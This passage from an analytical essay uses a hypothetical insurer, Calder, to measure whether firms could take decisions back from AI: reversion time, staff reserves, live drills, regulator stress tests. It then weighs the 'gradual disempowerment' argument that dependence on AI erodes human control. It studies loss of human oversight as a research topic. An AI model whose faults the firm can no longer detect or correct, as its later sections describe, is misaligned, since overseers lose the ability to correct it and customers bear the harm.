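After an overnight withdrawal, Calder's backlog grows for nine months, reaching 252,000 claims. Its 250 assessors can then decide the 50,000 claims that arrive each month but no more, so the backlog stays at that level. If they all worked 10 per cent faster, clearing it would take more than four years.

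Calder's finances are stronger. People cost £26 more per decision than the AI, or £1.092 million more a month, so monthly profit falls severely, from £1.25 million to £0.158 million, but the firm survives. It can also pay for the transition out of income if the AI keeps working until the end. Provided that the £26,000 a head includes trainees' wages, Calder's profit over the nine months is about £2.5 million after recruitment and training costs, compared with £11.25 million if it had changed nothing.

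A price rise of about 4.4 per cent would restore the old profit if every customer stayed. If Calder alone reverted, it would lose about 13 per cent of its customers, assuming a price sensitivity of 3. If all insurers reverted, it would lose 1.3 per cent, assuming a sensitivity of 0.3.

Suppose £20 million of Calder's original monthly costs, and all the extra cost of human decisions, rise and fall with the number of customers. After the price rise, its monthly profit would be about £0.59 million if it reverted alone and £1.18 million if everyone did. Both are more than the £0.158 million it would earn by leaving prices unchanged.

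### Changing one assumption

Calder's hiring rate is a guess until it has tried to recruit. Changing that figure alone gives these results:

| New assessors hired a month | Reversion time | Claims beyond the staff's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 months | 399,000 |
| 30 | 9 months | 252,000 |
| 60 | 6 months | 180,000 |

Halving the hiring rate adds seven months, while doubling it saves only three, because training takes three months however many people start at once. The manual capacity share, the recruitment bill and the eventual profit are the same in all three cases, so a board that saw only those figures could not tell whether reversion takes half a year or well over a year.

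Shortening the notice period from three months to one day, by contrast, would leave the reversion time at nine months.

### Setting the pass marks

British financial regulation offers a non-arbitrary way to choose pass marks. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines an impact tolerance as the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service. Any further disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. Firms must express this tolerance as a length of time, together with any other relevant measures. The rules cover banks and insurers regulated under Solvency II, among others. According to the law firm Covington (2026), firms must also map the people and technology behind each important service and test whether they could stay within their tolerances in a "severe but plausible" disruption.

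Calder can work backwards from how long its customers can wait. Say that 30 per cent of claims are urgent, such as those for flooded homes, and that the board allows five days to decide them. The board also wants people to be handling the full workload within six months. Urgent claims arrive at 15,000 a month, but the assessors can decide only 8,000, so if Calder withdrew the AI overnight, it would soon miss the five-day limit. If it gave urgent claims priority, it would have enough assessors to keep up with new ones after four months, when the second group of recruits qualified.

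To keep up with urgent claims from the first day, Calder would need 75 practised assessors instead of 40. The extra 35 would take 7,000 claims a month from the AI and cost an additional £182,000 a month, about 15 per cent of profit. The board can then decide whether the protection is worth that cost.

The reserve also has to last until new staff are trained. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example in which an organisation loses 10 per cent of its checking ability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The organisation must start with 37 per cent more ability than it needs. If Calder lost 2 per cent of its assessors each month, it would need 79 at the start to have 75 in the third month, just before the first recruits qualify.

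Calder could instead weigh the cost of the reserve against the probability of needing it. The reserve might then be much smaller, because a rare event adds little to expected cost. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, the organisation with the best automated checker caught 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5 per cent when it first failed, because keeping people in practice had stopped being worth the money. Gan and Gan also note that a firm can seldom tell from its own history how likely a rare interruption is. A minimum standard does not depend on that estimate, though it can cost more on average than the losses it prevents.

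With an assumed result for the technical layer, Calder's profile is:

| Layer | Measure | Result | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right | Notice to supplier | 3 months | At most 6 months | Pass |
| Technical switch-off | Time to halt | 1 minute | At most 1 hour | Pass |
| In-house skill | Manual capacity share | 16% | At least 30% | Fail |
| In-house skill | Reversion time | 9 months | At most 6 months | Fail |
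| Economic survival | Monthly profit after reversion | £0.158 million | Above zero | Pass |

Calder fails, and the table shows that it should spend on assessors before lawyers. A complete profile would have more rows, including one for the accuracy of unaided decisions.

A firm that sets its own tolerance can choose one it already meets. The FCA has warned firms against narrow tolerances based only on time, and against complacency about how easily they could replace a supplier, according to New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (2026). Calder should therefore also set limits on the number of claims waiting and the share decided wrongly.

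### Borrowing the regulators' tests

The scenarios need more adaptation than the tolerances. Regulators want a service to continue or recover, and the FCA describes firms investing in back-ups and standby data centres. These measures help if the AI system will be restored. To learn about reversion, Calder needs a scenario in which the system is permanently withdrawn and no other AI replaces it.

A firm should expect to fail that test at first. The law firm HFW reports that the FCA considers it good practice to test scenarios that would breach a firm's tolerances and to plan how to fix the weaknesses. The FCA also found that some firms claimed they could recover from every scenario but lacked evidence that they had tested severe enough ones. With AI in particular, firms seem more confident than their testing justifies. KPMG (2026) reported in July that more than nine in ten banking executives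 said they could withstand a large-scale AI disruption, but around half had run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter had run none.

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems might trigger, as Reuters reported in *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational testing. In November the Bank confirmed that its 2027 operational resilience stress test would cover threats from advanced AI, with an emphasis on cyber incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). A bank could fight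 off every AI-assisted attack in such a test and still have nobody who could approve a loan without its own AI.

### From a desk exercise to a live drill

The cheapest test is a desk exercise, in which managers spend an afternoon talking through what they would do. It can reveal that two departments plan to borrow the same ten assessors, or that nobody knows who may order the shutdown, but not how many claims an assessor decides in a day or how many of those decisions are wrong.

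The next step up is a shadow test, in which assessors decide copies of claims without seeing the AI's answers, while the AI's decisions take effect. This measures the assessors' accuracy without risk to customers, but they don't have to deal with angry claimants, and they may take less care because they know their decisions don't count. A live revocation drill adds the pressure of dealing with claimants and making decisions that take effect.

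For a three-month drill, a computer could randomly pick ten of the 40 assessors and 2,000 claims a month for them to handle from those the AI would otherwise decide. Random selection stops managers from choosing easy claims or building a special team that does every drill. The claims should come from the AI's share because the 8,000 that people already decide may be unusual. If the AI passes its hardest cases to people, an assessor who decides 200 of those a month might get through 300 ordinary ones.

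Temporary staff would cover the ten assessors' normal work. At an extra £26 for each of the 6,000 claims, the drill would cost £156,000, about an eighth of one month's profit. Calder also needs a complete list of what it has delegated, so that it knows what to sample from. *HAIF* recommends that every team keep a registry recording each task it has given to AI, why it did so, and how well the AI has performed.

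Three months is long enough for the novelty to wear off, and too long for most people to keep up by working late.

The quality check can use the same blind marking as the unaided test of staff skill, on 600 decisions by people and 600 by the AI. Calder has to put all the decisions into the same format first, because an AI's letters are often easy to recognise. If people get 8 per cent wrong and the AI 5 per cent, the margin of error on the three-point difference is nearly three points either way, so a drill of this size would reliably detect only a larger gap.

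Mistakes in both directions have to count, since an assessor who refuses every claim will catch every fraud. Gan and Gan use a standard measure that combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Imagine an assessor who flags 90 per cent of inflated repair bills but also 40 per cent of honest ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.5. A colleague who flags 75 per cent of the inflated bills and 10 per cent of the honest ones gets about 2.0, and is probably better at telling them apart. With 100 bills of each kind, though, the gap between the two could easily be chance. A random sample may contain few inflated bills, so Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in files that the firm has otherwise verified.

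Calder needs to write its stopping rules before the drill starts. It might end the drill if an urgent claim waits more than five days, or if a weekly check finds more than 10 per cent of decisions wrong. Another team should then take over the unfinished claims. Calder should count a drill that stops early as a result, and record the date and cause. Otherwise, managers could avoid bad results by abandoning drills that were going badly.

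One good drill is weak evidence of how a firm would perform a year later. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that people's unaided performance holds up until they have delegated a critical amount and then drops sharply. It proposes measuring unaided performance periodically to see whether the decline is gradual or sudden. If the prediction is right, a firm could do well in two drills and very badly in the third.

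Some professions require regular practice as well as tests. Gan and Gan cite American rules under which a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Calder could require each assessor to decide a minimum number of claims unaided every quarter, and give supervised work to anyone who falls short.

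### Gaming, warning and what a drill misses

Once managers' bonuses depend on the profile, they have a reason to improve the figures in the easiest way they can. They could list former assessors who have forgotten the work, or count a claim as decided by a human because somebody clicked "approve". Someone outside the claims department should therefore draw the sample and appoint the markers. Only people who have recently passed a blind test should count towards the manual capacity share. Gan and Gan warn against extrapolating from "an impressive demonstration with every resource available".

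Advance warning also improves the results. Staff who hear in January about a drill in March can study, and their managers can clear the backlog beforehand. An announced drill is still a fair test of a planned reversion, which would also come with warning. Calder should tell staff only that a drill will happen sometime that year if it wants to learn about a sudden withdrawal. One drill of each kind would show roughly how much difference the preparation makes.

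The nine-month reversion time depends on hiring, which a drill with existing staff does not test. Calder could test this by recruiting five assessors and timing the process, for about £130,000. The drill also does not test operation at full scale. Ten people deciding 4 per cent of the claims can ask an experienced colleague for help, but a department of 250, most of them new, would need many more managers.

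Customers with annual policies may also not leave until months after the drill ends. Because Calder chose the claims at random, it can compare the renewal rate of customers in the drill with that of customers whose claims the AI decided. If 80 per cent normally renew, 6,000 claims from different customers would be enough to detect a fall of about one and a half percentage points.

Even that comparison excludes the 13 per cent who would leave because of higher prices. Calder can estimate that share only with a separate price test.

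### From one firm to a whole market

A regulator that wants a single profile for all insurers can combine their manual capacity shares if it weights them by the number of claims. If Calder can handle 16 per cent of its 50,000 claims and a small rival can handle 80 per cent of 5,000, together they can handle 12,000 out of 55,000, or 22 per cent. The simple average of 48 per cent would greatly overstate their combined capacity.

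No weighted average of firms' reversion times shows how long they would take to revert together. Ten insurers identical to Calder would each report nine months, because each expects to hire 30 assessors a month. But if all ten reverted at once and the country could supply only 100 recruits a month, hiring the 2,100 they need would take 21 months, and the last recruits would qualify 23 months after the decision. Any weighted average of the ten answers would still be nine months, because each answer is correct for a firm that reverts alone.

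Their predicted customer losses are also inconsistent with each other, because each of the ten expects to lose 13 per cent of its customers, mostly to the other nine.

Higher pay might enlarge the pool by bringing people out of retirement. A regulator could also have the insurers revert one after another. At 100 recruits a month, this would still take at least 23 months, but the AI could keep deciding claims at the firms that were waiting. The regulator could not do this if the AI had become unsafe to use.

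Firms that share a supplier may have to stop using AI at the same time. The trade body UK Finance notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says common technologies and providers are deepening the links between financial firms. A regulator should therefore group firms by supplier. For each supplier, it can add up the number of people all its customers would need to hire if they had to take decisions back from AI, and compare the total with the number available.

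### Who has the figures

Very little of this information is public. The national indicators that Tran examined largely do not measure feasible exit. Data on individual firms are better in finance than in most industries. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in a series it runs with the FCA. It was published on 26 October and put AI adoption among UK financial firms at 86 per cent, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

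凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) also reports that four in five respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the reported relationships for cloud services and computing power. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they assessed themselves.

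These figures show how dependent firms are on their suppliers, but not how much work they could do without AI. The Bank and the FCA could find out by asking in the next survey how many decisions the AI makes, how many staff have decided such cases unaided in the past three months, and how long the firm's longest live drill lasted. Counts and dates are harder to embellish than an executive's opinion about resilience. The full profile would fit well in the annual self-assessments that firms already prepare for their boards under the FCA's rules.

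Other industries have no equivalent supervisor, so the work would fall to national statistics offices, which already survey firms about AI use. They could also count the trained assessors, accountants or programmers in the country, which no individual firm can do. Auditors could check the results of drills.

Firms will be reluctant to publish their profiles. A supplier that learned of Calder's nine-month reversion time would know how hard it could push in the next price negotiation. A regulator could collect the profiles in confidence and publish only market-wide figures, including an estimate of how long reversion would take if every firm tried it at once.

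## Whether losing the ability to switch off means losing control

Ten insurers like Calder would need 23 months to return claims handling to people. This might mean AI already controls claims at those firms, but their managers could disagree because they still choose the supplier, set the budget and decide what each policy covers.

The best-known argument that such dependence could become a loss of human control is about whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI tried to seize power. These institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also need people's work, which gives even selfish rulers and employers a reason to keep people fed, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI does the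 work, rulers and employers lose that reason, and people have less money and bargaining power to influence these institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues say little about whether a firm could switch its AI off. Applied to firms, their argument needs four premises:

| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Competition pushes firms to delegate decisions to AI | Kulveit and colleagues state it |
| Effective revocability falls while formal revocability stays | A reconstruction from their remarks on skills and on states |
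| A power that is too costly to use gives no control | A reconstruction |
| Once most firms are in this position, people can no longer correct the economy's direction | They state the conclusion but reach it by another route |

The wider argument for this conclusion relies on wages. People who earn less matter less as customers and taxpayers, so firms and governments give them less attention. That could happen even if every firm were able to take back the decisions it had delegated to AI, because firms might not want to. Effective revocability is therefore only one of the things the wider argument depends on.

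### Whether competition forces firms to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more control. The evidence on factories without robots supports this. But AI's measured effects on the average firm are still small, and few British financial firms give AI agents much autonomy, so the premise is mainly a forecast about more capable systems.

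Competition may also favour partial delegation for a while. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. An insurer whose assessors work alongside AI would keep at least some of their skill.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out opposition, conflict and changes of mind. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does, just as a sound bank can fail because its depositors expect it to. If customers came to believe that AI refuses valid claims, some would move to an insurer with human assessors, whether or not the belief was true.

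Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Neither side measures how strong these forces are, so the disagreement remains open.

### Whether firms lose the way back

The Finnish accountants lost the ability to do their work, while the Norwegian doctors mostly kept theirs. A firm can also pay to preserve skill. The 35 extra assessors that Calder needs to handle urgent claims would cost about 0.7 per cent of its revenue. If Calder passed this cost on to customers with a price sensitivity of 3, it would lose about 2 per cent of them. Competition makes keeping such a reserve unattractive, but not impossible at that cost.

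Other losses are beyond a single firm's control. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for work they expect AI to take over. A school-leaver who thinks claims assessment will disappear in five years will choose another trade, even if no insurer has delegated anything yet. Calder would then have fewer people to hire, however well it looked after its own staff.

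Business can also become too fast for people to keep up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a cycle in which AI-managed operations set the pace and firms need more AI to match it. Suppose garages start using AI to book repairs and hold each offer open for only ten minutes. An assessor who takes two days to reply would be as skilled as before but would miss the offers, so Calder's manual capacity share for those repairs would fall to almost nothing.

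Neither mechanism is inevitable, but together with the evidence on skill, they make it reasonable to expect revocability to fall in firms that delegate heavily and do nothing to prevent it.

### How much control a costly power gives

A costly right to revoke still protects the firm against the largest failures, as with Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation. The claim that a power too costly to use gives no control is therefore too strong if taken literally.

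Reversion would cost Calder about £13 million a year, or £26 for each claim the AI now decides. Suppose that the AI sometimes sends a file to the wrong department, and that each mistake costs Calder £200 in complaint handling and the customer £1,000 in hotel bills while a flooded house stands unrepaired. On cost alone, Calder has no reason to revoke the delegation until the AI's error rate is 13 percentage points higher than that of people. By then, customers would be losing more than £65 million a year.

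Calder's managers are choosing sensibly for Calder, and they can still take the decisions back, as they would in a bad enough case. Their customers have much less protection, because the managers weigh the cost of revocation against Calder's losses and can ignore most of the customers' losses. A more accurate premise is that a power that is costly to use gives its holder no control over harms that cost the holder less than using it.

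### The electricity objection

Calder could not give up electricity either. Its phones and files would stop working the same day, and its manual capacity share would be close to zero. It also could not go back to paper ledgers, because none of its employees has ever kept one. Yet nobody says that electricity or accounting software has disempowered Calder's managers. If being unable to go back were enough to lose control, most firms would have lost it generations ago, and few people would have noticed any harm.

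The strongest objection to the argument is that a firm can lose the ability to switch AI off without losing control of it. This fits the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who, according to a notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2025), regard AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity and reject treating it like a separate species. *Superintelligence Strategy* also compares AI to electricity, but it likens AI to power grids that nobody can shut off without immense cost, and counts such entanglement as an erosion of control. The grid is a poor example of that erosion, because firms depend on it completely and still decide what to do with the electricity.

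The natural reply is that electricity does not make decisions. It powers a computer whether the computer approves a claim or refuses it. The power company can raise Calder's bill or cut off its supply, but it cannot choose which claims Calder pays. Kulveit's February 2026 essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* similarly contrasts a tractor, which makes a farmer more productive without making many decisions, with advanced AI, which may act more like a worker than a tool.

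### Credit scores and trading programs

Credit scoring is a hard case for this reply. A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for things like income and past repayments, and the bank decides how many points are enough for a loan. The bank seems to choose the goal, which is to lend to people who will repay, and the scorecard only measures applicants.

But suppose two scorecards each approve 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 3 per cent of borrowers default under either. Each approves 900 people whom the other refuses. The bank cannot use repayment rates to choose between these two groups, so if it installs whichever scorecard its supplier offers, the scorecard determines which group gets loans.

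A scoring system can also preserve goals that nobody would now choose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "value lock-in", in which influential AI systems keep harmful or outdated values in place, and asks what AI would be like if developers had trained it in the 1960s. A lending model trained then would have learned from banks that often refused a married woman credit without her husband's signature.

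Even so, a bank can keep control of a simple scorecard that it could never stop using. Its staff can read all the weights, see which applicants they exclude and change a weight in an afternoon.

An automated trading program with orders to sell 10,000 shares by four o'clock at the best available price chooses only how to sell them. Knight Capital's router had no goals of its own either, yet the firm lost control of it for 45 minutes. Thousands of trading programs together also help to set share prices, which affect how cheaply companies can raise money, though no program or owner chose that overall result.

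Whether a system chooses between ends is therefore an unreliable test. It correctly separates electricity from an AI that assesses claims, but it misses Knight's program and is unclear for credit scores. A better test is whether people at the firm can see how the system uses its discretion and change that while it keeps running. Electricity has no discretion, and a scorecard has some that is in plain view. Calder's AI has a great deal, and how much of it Calder can see depends on what the firm does.

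### Control without leaving

Revocation is only one way to control a system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. While its claims stay delegated, Calder can change the system's goals, audit its decisions, overrule individual ones or replace the system with another.

Calder could audit and overrule the AI's decisions with six or seven people, whereas reversion would need 210 new ones. Two assessors could check a random 400 decisions a month. If 5 per cent were wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. If 2 per cent of customers appealed against the AI's decisions, Calder would have 840 appeals a month, enough work for four or five assessors.

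A small team can still miss faults. If a fault affects one claim in a thousand, a monthly sample of 400 claims would include an affected claim only about one month in three. Appeals help only the customers who make them, and people who don't know a decision was wrong seldom appeal.

To change the system's goals, Calder needs a supplier that allows the change and a way to tell whether it worked. For example, Calder might instruct the AI to stop asking for photographs for water-damage claims below £500. If the share of small claims it pays within a day does not rise, the instruction has failed, even if the settings page shows the change.

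Each of these options needs people who can recognise a wrong decision. Even if Calder replaces the system, somebody has to judge whether the new one is better. A firm that has lost all its assessors has lost its fallback and can no longer tell whether its other controls work. It could use a second AI as the auditor, but that would miss any fault the two systems shared.

### Complaining when you cannot leave

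Calder can also complain to its supplier. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation that is getting worse (exit) from trying to change it by complaining (voice). Voice usually works better if the person complaining could leave. But exit can also weaken voice, as Hirschman had seen with Nigeria's railways. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and the state-backed railway could afford to lose them, so it had little pressure to improve.

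Calder can switch AI suppliers but cannot easily stop using AI. Its supplier has reason to act on complaints about price or slow service, because Calder could move to a competitor. The supplier has less reason to fix a fault that all the available systems share, such as treating unusual claims with too much suspicion, because Calder could not avoid it by switching. Calder's customers have the same problem if all ten insurers use one model.

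A credible threat to leave doesn't guarantee success either. The Pentagon could replace Claude and said it would, but Anthropic still refused its terms.

Voice can work without exit if a third party can enforce it. An ombudsman can order an insurer to pay, and a regulator can fine it. Most citizens cannot easily leave their country, yet governments listen to them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments also listen because they need their citizens' taxes, labour and cooperation, and that states funded by oil tend to be less responsive. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, citizens could keep their votes and still lose influence.

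### Whether a government could switch AI off for everyone

Firms may not need to be able to take back decisions from AI on their own if a government can make them all do it together. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal to house AI agents in a new kind of corporation, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that delegation alone does not disempower people who keep real decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

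A law would solve the problem of going first. To make it work, a government would need:

- a record of which firms have delegated which decisions;
- enough trained people to make those decisions, or time to train them;
- a way to catch firms that cheat;
- protection against foreign competitors that still use AI;
- the ability to do its own work without the systems it is banning.

The order of June 2026 shows how little of this an off switch provides, since customers of the two withdrawn models simply used others.

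Calder would be tempted to cheat, because it could save about £13 million a year by secretly keeping its AI. If inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of catching it each year, the fine would have to exceed £130 million, almost nine years of its present profit, to deter it. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that the more value is lost by following a rule, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They also fear that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies will be those where people have the least influence. They therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

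David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, was gloomier when he spoke to Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find no workable way to slow automation, because any party in power will face the same competitive pressure. His prediction goes further than the evidence, because governments have acted together against profitable products before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers could replace those chemicals with others, and it would be harder for firms to return collectively to human decision-making.

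In the 2025 essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes a pattern in such debates. When people hear that workers may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute money. When they hear that the state may also become less responsive, they put their trust in culture or democratic institutions. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of these systems could weaken for the same reason, that they depend less on people. A fair test of a ban on AI in claims is whether the government could carry it out with the inspectors, courts and tax revenue it would have at the time, which may be very different from those it has today.

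### Control by whom

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everybody would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI. The heads of a few states and leading AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of the danger, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small group of people unless the AI is misaligned, pursuing aims its users don't share. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

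Duvenaud answers that ownership may not last. England's aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Duvenaud admits to having no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep some small share forever. The kings are also a doubtful precedent for a quiet loss of power, since Parliament's side fought and executed Charles I, and James II fled from an invading army.

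Davidson compares the leaders' problem to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but loses if the other stops cooperating. With the compensation claims included, each of the two clothes shops earns £1.5 million a year if both revoke and £1 million if both keep their AI. A shop that secretly went back to AI would gain £4 million in the first year. If its rival then did the same, the cheat would lose £500,000 a year from then on. That loss is worth £5 million today at a discount rate of 10 per cent but only £3.3 million at 15 per cent, so cooperation holds at 10 per cent but fails at 15. Cooperation would be harder still among thousands of firms, where nobody could watch everyone else.

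Davidson also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could benefit people, and even increase their effective control, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. Calder's policyholders might well agree if the AI made fewer mistakes than the assessors had. Kulveit responds in *Shell Games and Flinches* by asking whose wishes the AI follows. Powerful companies and governments will build the most capable systems, and those systems won't necessarily represent the individuals they affect. For example, an AI could follow Calder's instructions perfectly and still serve the policyholders badly.

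Davidson would rather wait, since a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. Effective revocability matters most to this question of timing, because waiting is safe only while people can still change course, and trained assessors become scarcer each year that insurers leave claims to AI. Davidson expects powerful AI to help with the response, which might make up for such losses. A government that plans to wait should at least measure what it is losing in the meantime.

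### Telling harmless automation from lost control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Duvenaud has mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. But a high share of automated decisions is not itself a sign of trouble. For example, a bank's card-fraud software decides nearly every case, and few people want it to stop. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that researchers still need a framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, at least for military systems, and suggests looking for signs of it in data collected over time.

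For a single firm, these measurements over several years would help to distinguish the two:

| Measurement | Harmless automation | Lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Manual capacity share | Low | Low |
| Planted errors that the firm's own staff catch | Most of them, every year | Fewer each year |
| Changes to the system's instructions that alter its decisions as intended | Nearly all | Few, or nobody checks |
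| Time from finding a fault to correcting it | Steady or falling | Rising |
| Serious faults left in place because the firm cannot do without the system | None | Several, some of them years old |

The manual capacity share is low in both columns, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. Calder's accounting software would have a share close to zero and still belong in the middle column. A low share matters when the firm also becomes worse at noticing and correcting mistakes.

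The last row needs a written list of faults that the firm knows about but leaves in place. Suppose Calder learns that its AI underpays claims on older cars by an average of £150. The supplier won't fix the fault, every rival system has it too, and the managers decide that reversion would cost too much. They should record the fault, what it costs customers and why it remains. One entry proves little, since firms also put up with faults in their human staff. A list that grows every year, with the same reason beside each entry, would be good evidence that the right to switch off no longer affects what the firm does. An empty list is reassuring only if the staff still catch most planted errors, because a firm with no assessors would have an empty list too.

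A regulator could run a similar test on a whole market by ordering all ten insurers to correct the underpayment on older cars, then sampling their decisions three months later. If the payments had risen as ordered, people could still correct that part of the economy without switching off any AI system. If the insurers replied that neither they nor their suppliers could make the change, and that they could not manage without the systems, the regulator would have found a case of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.
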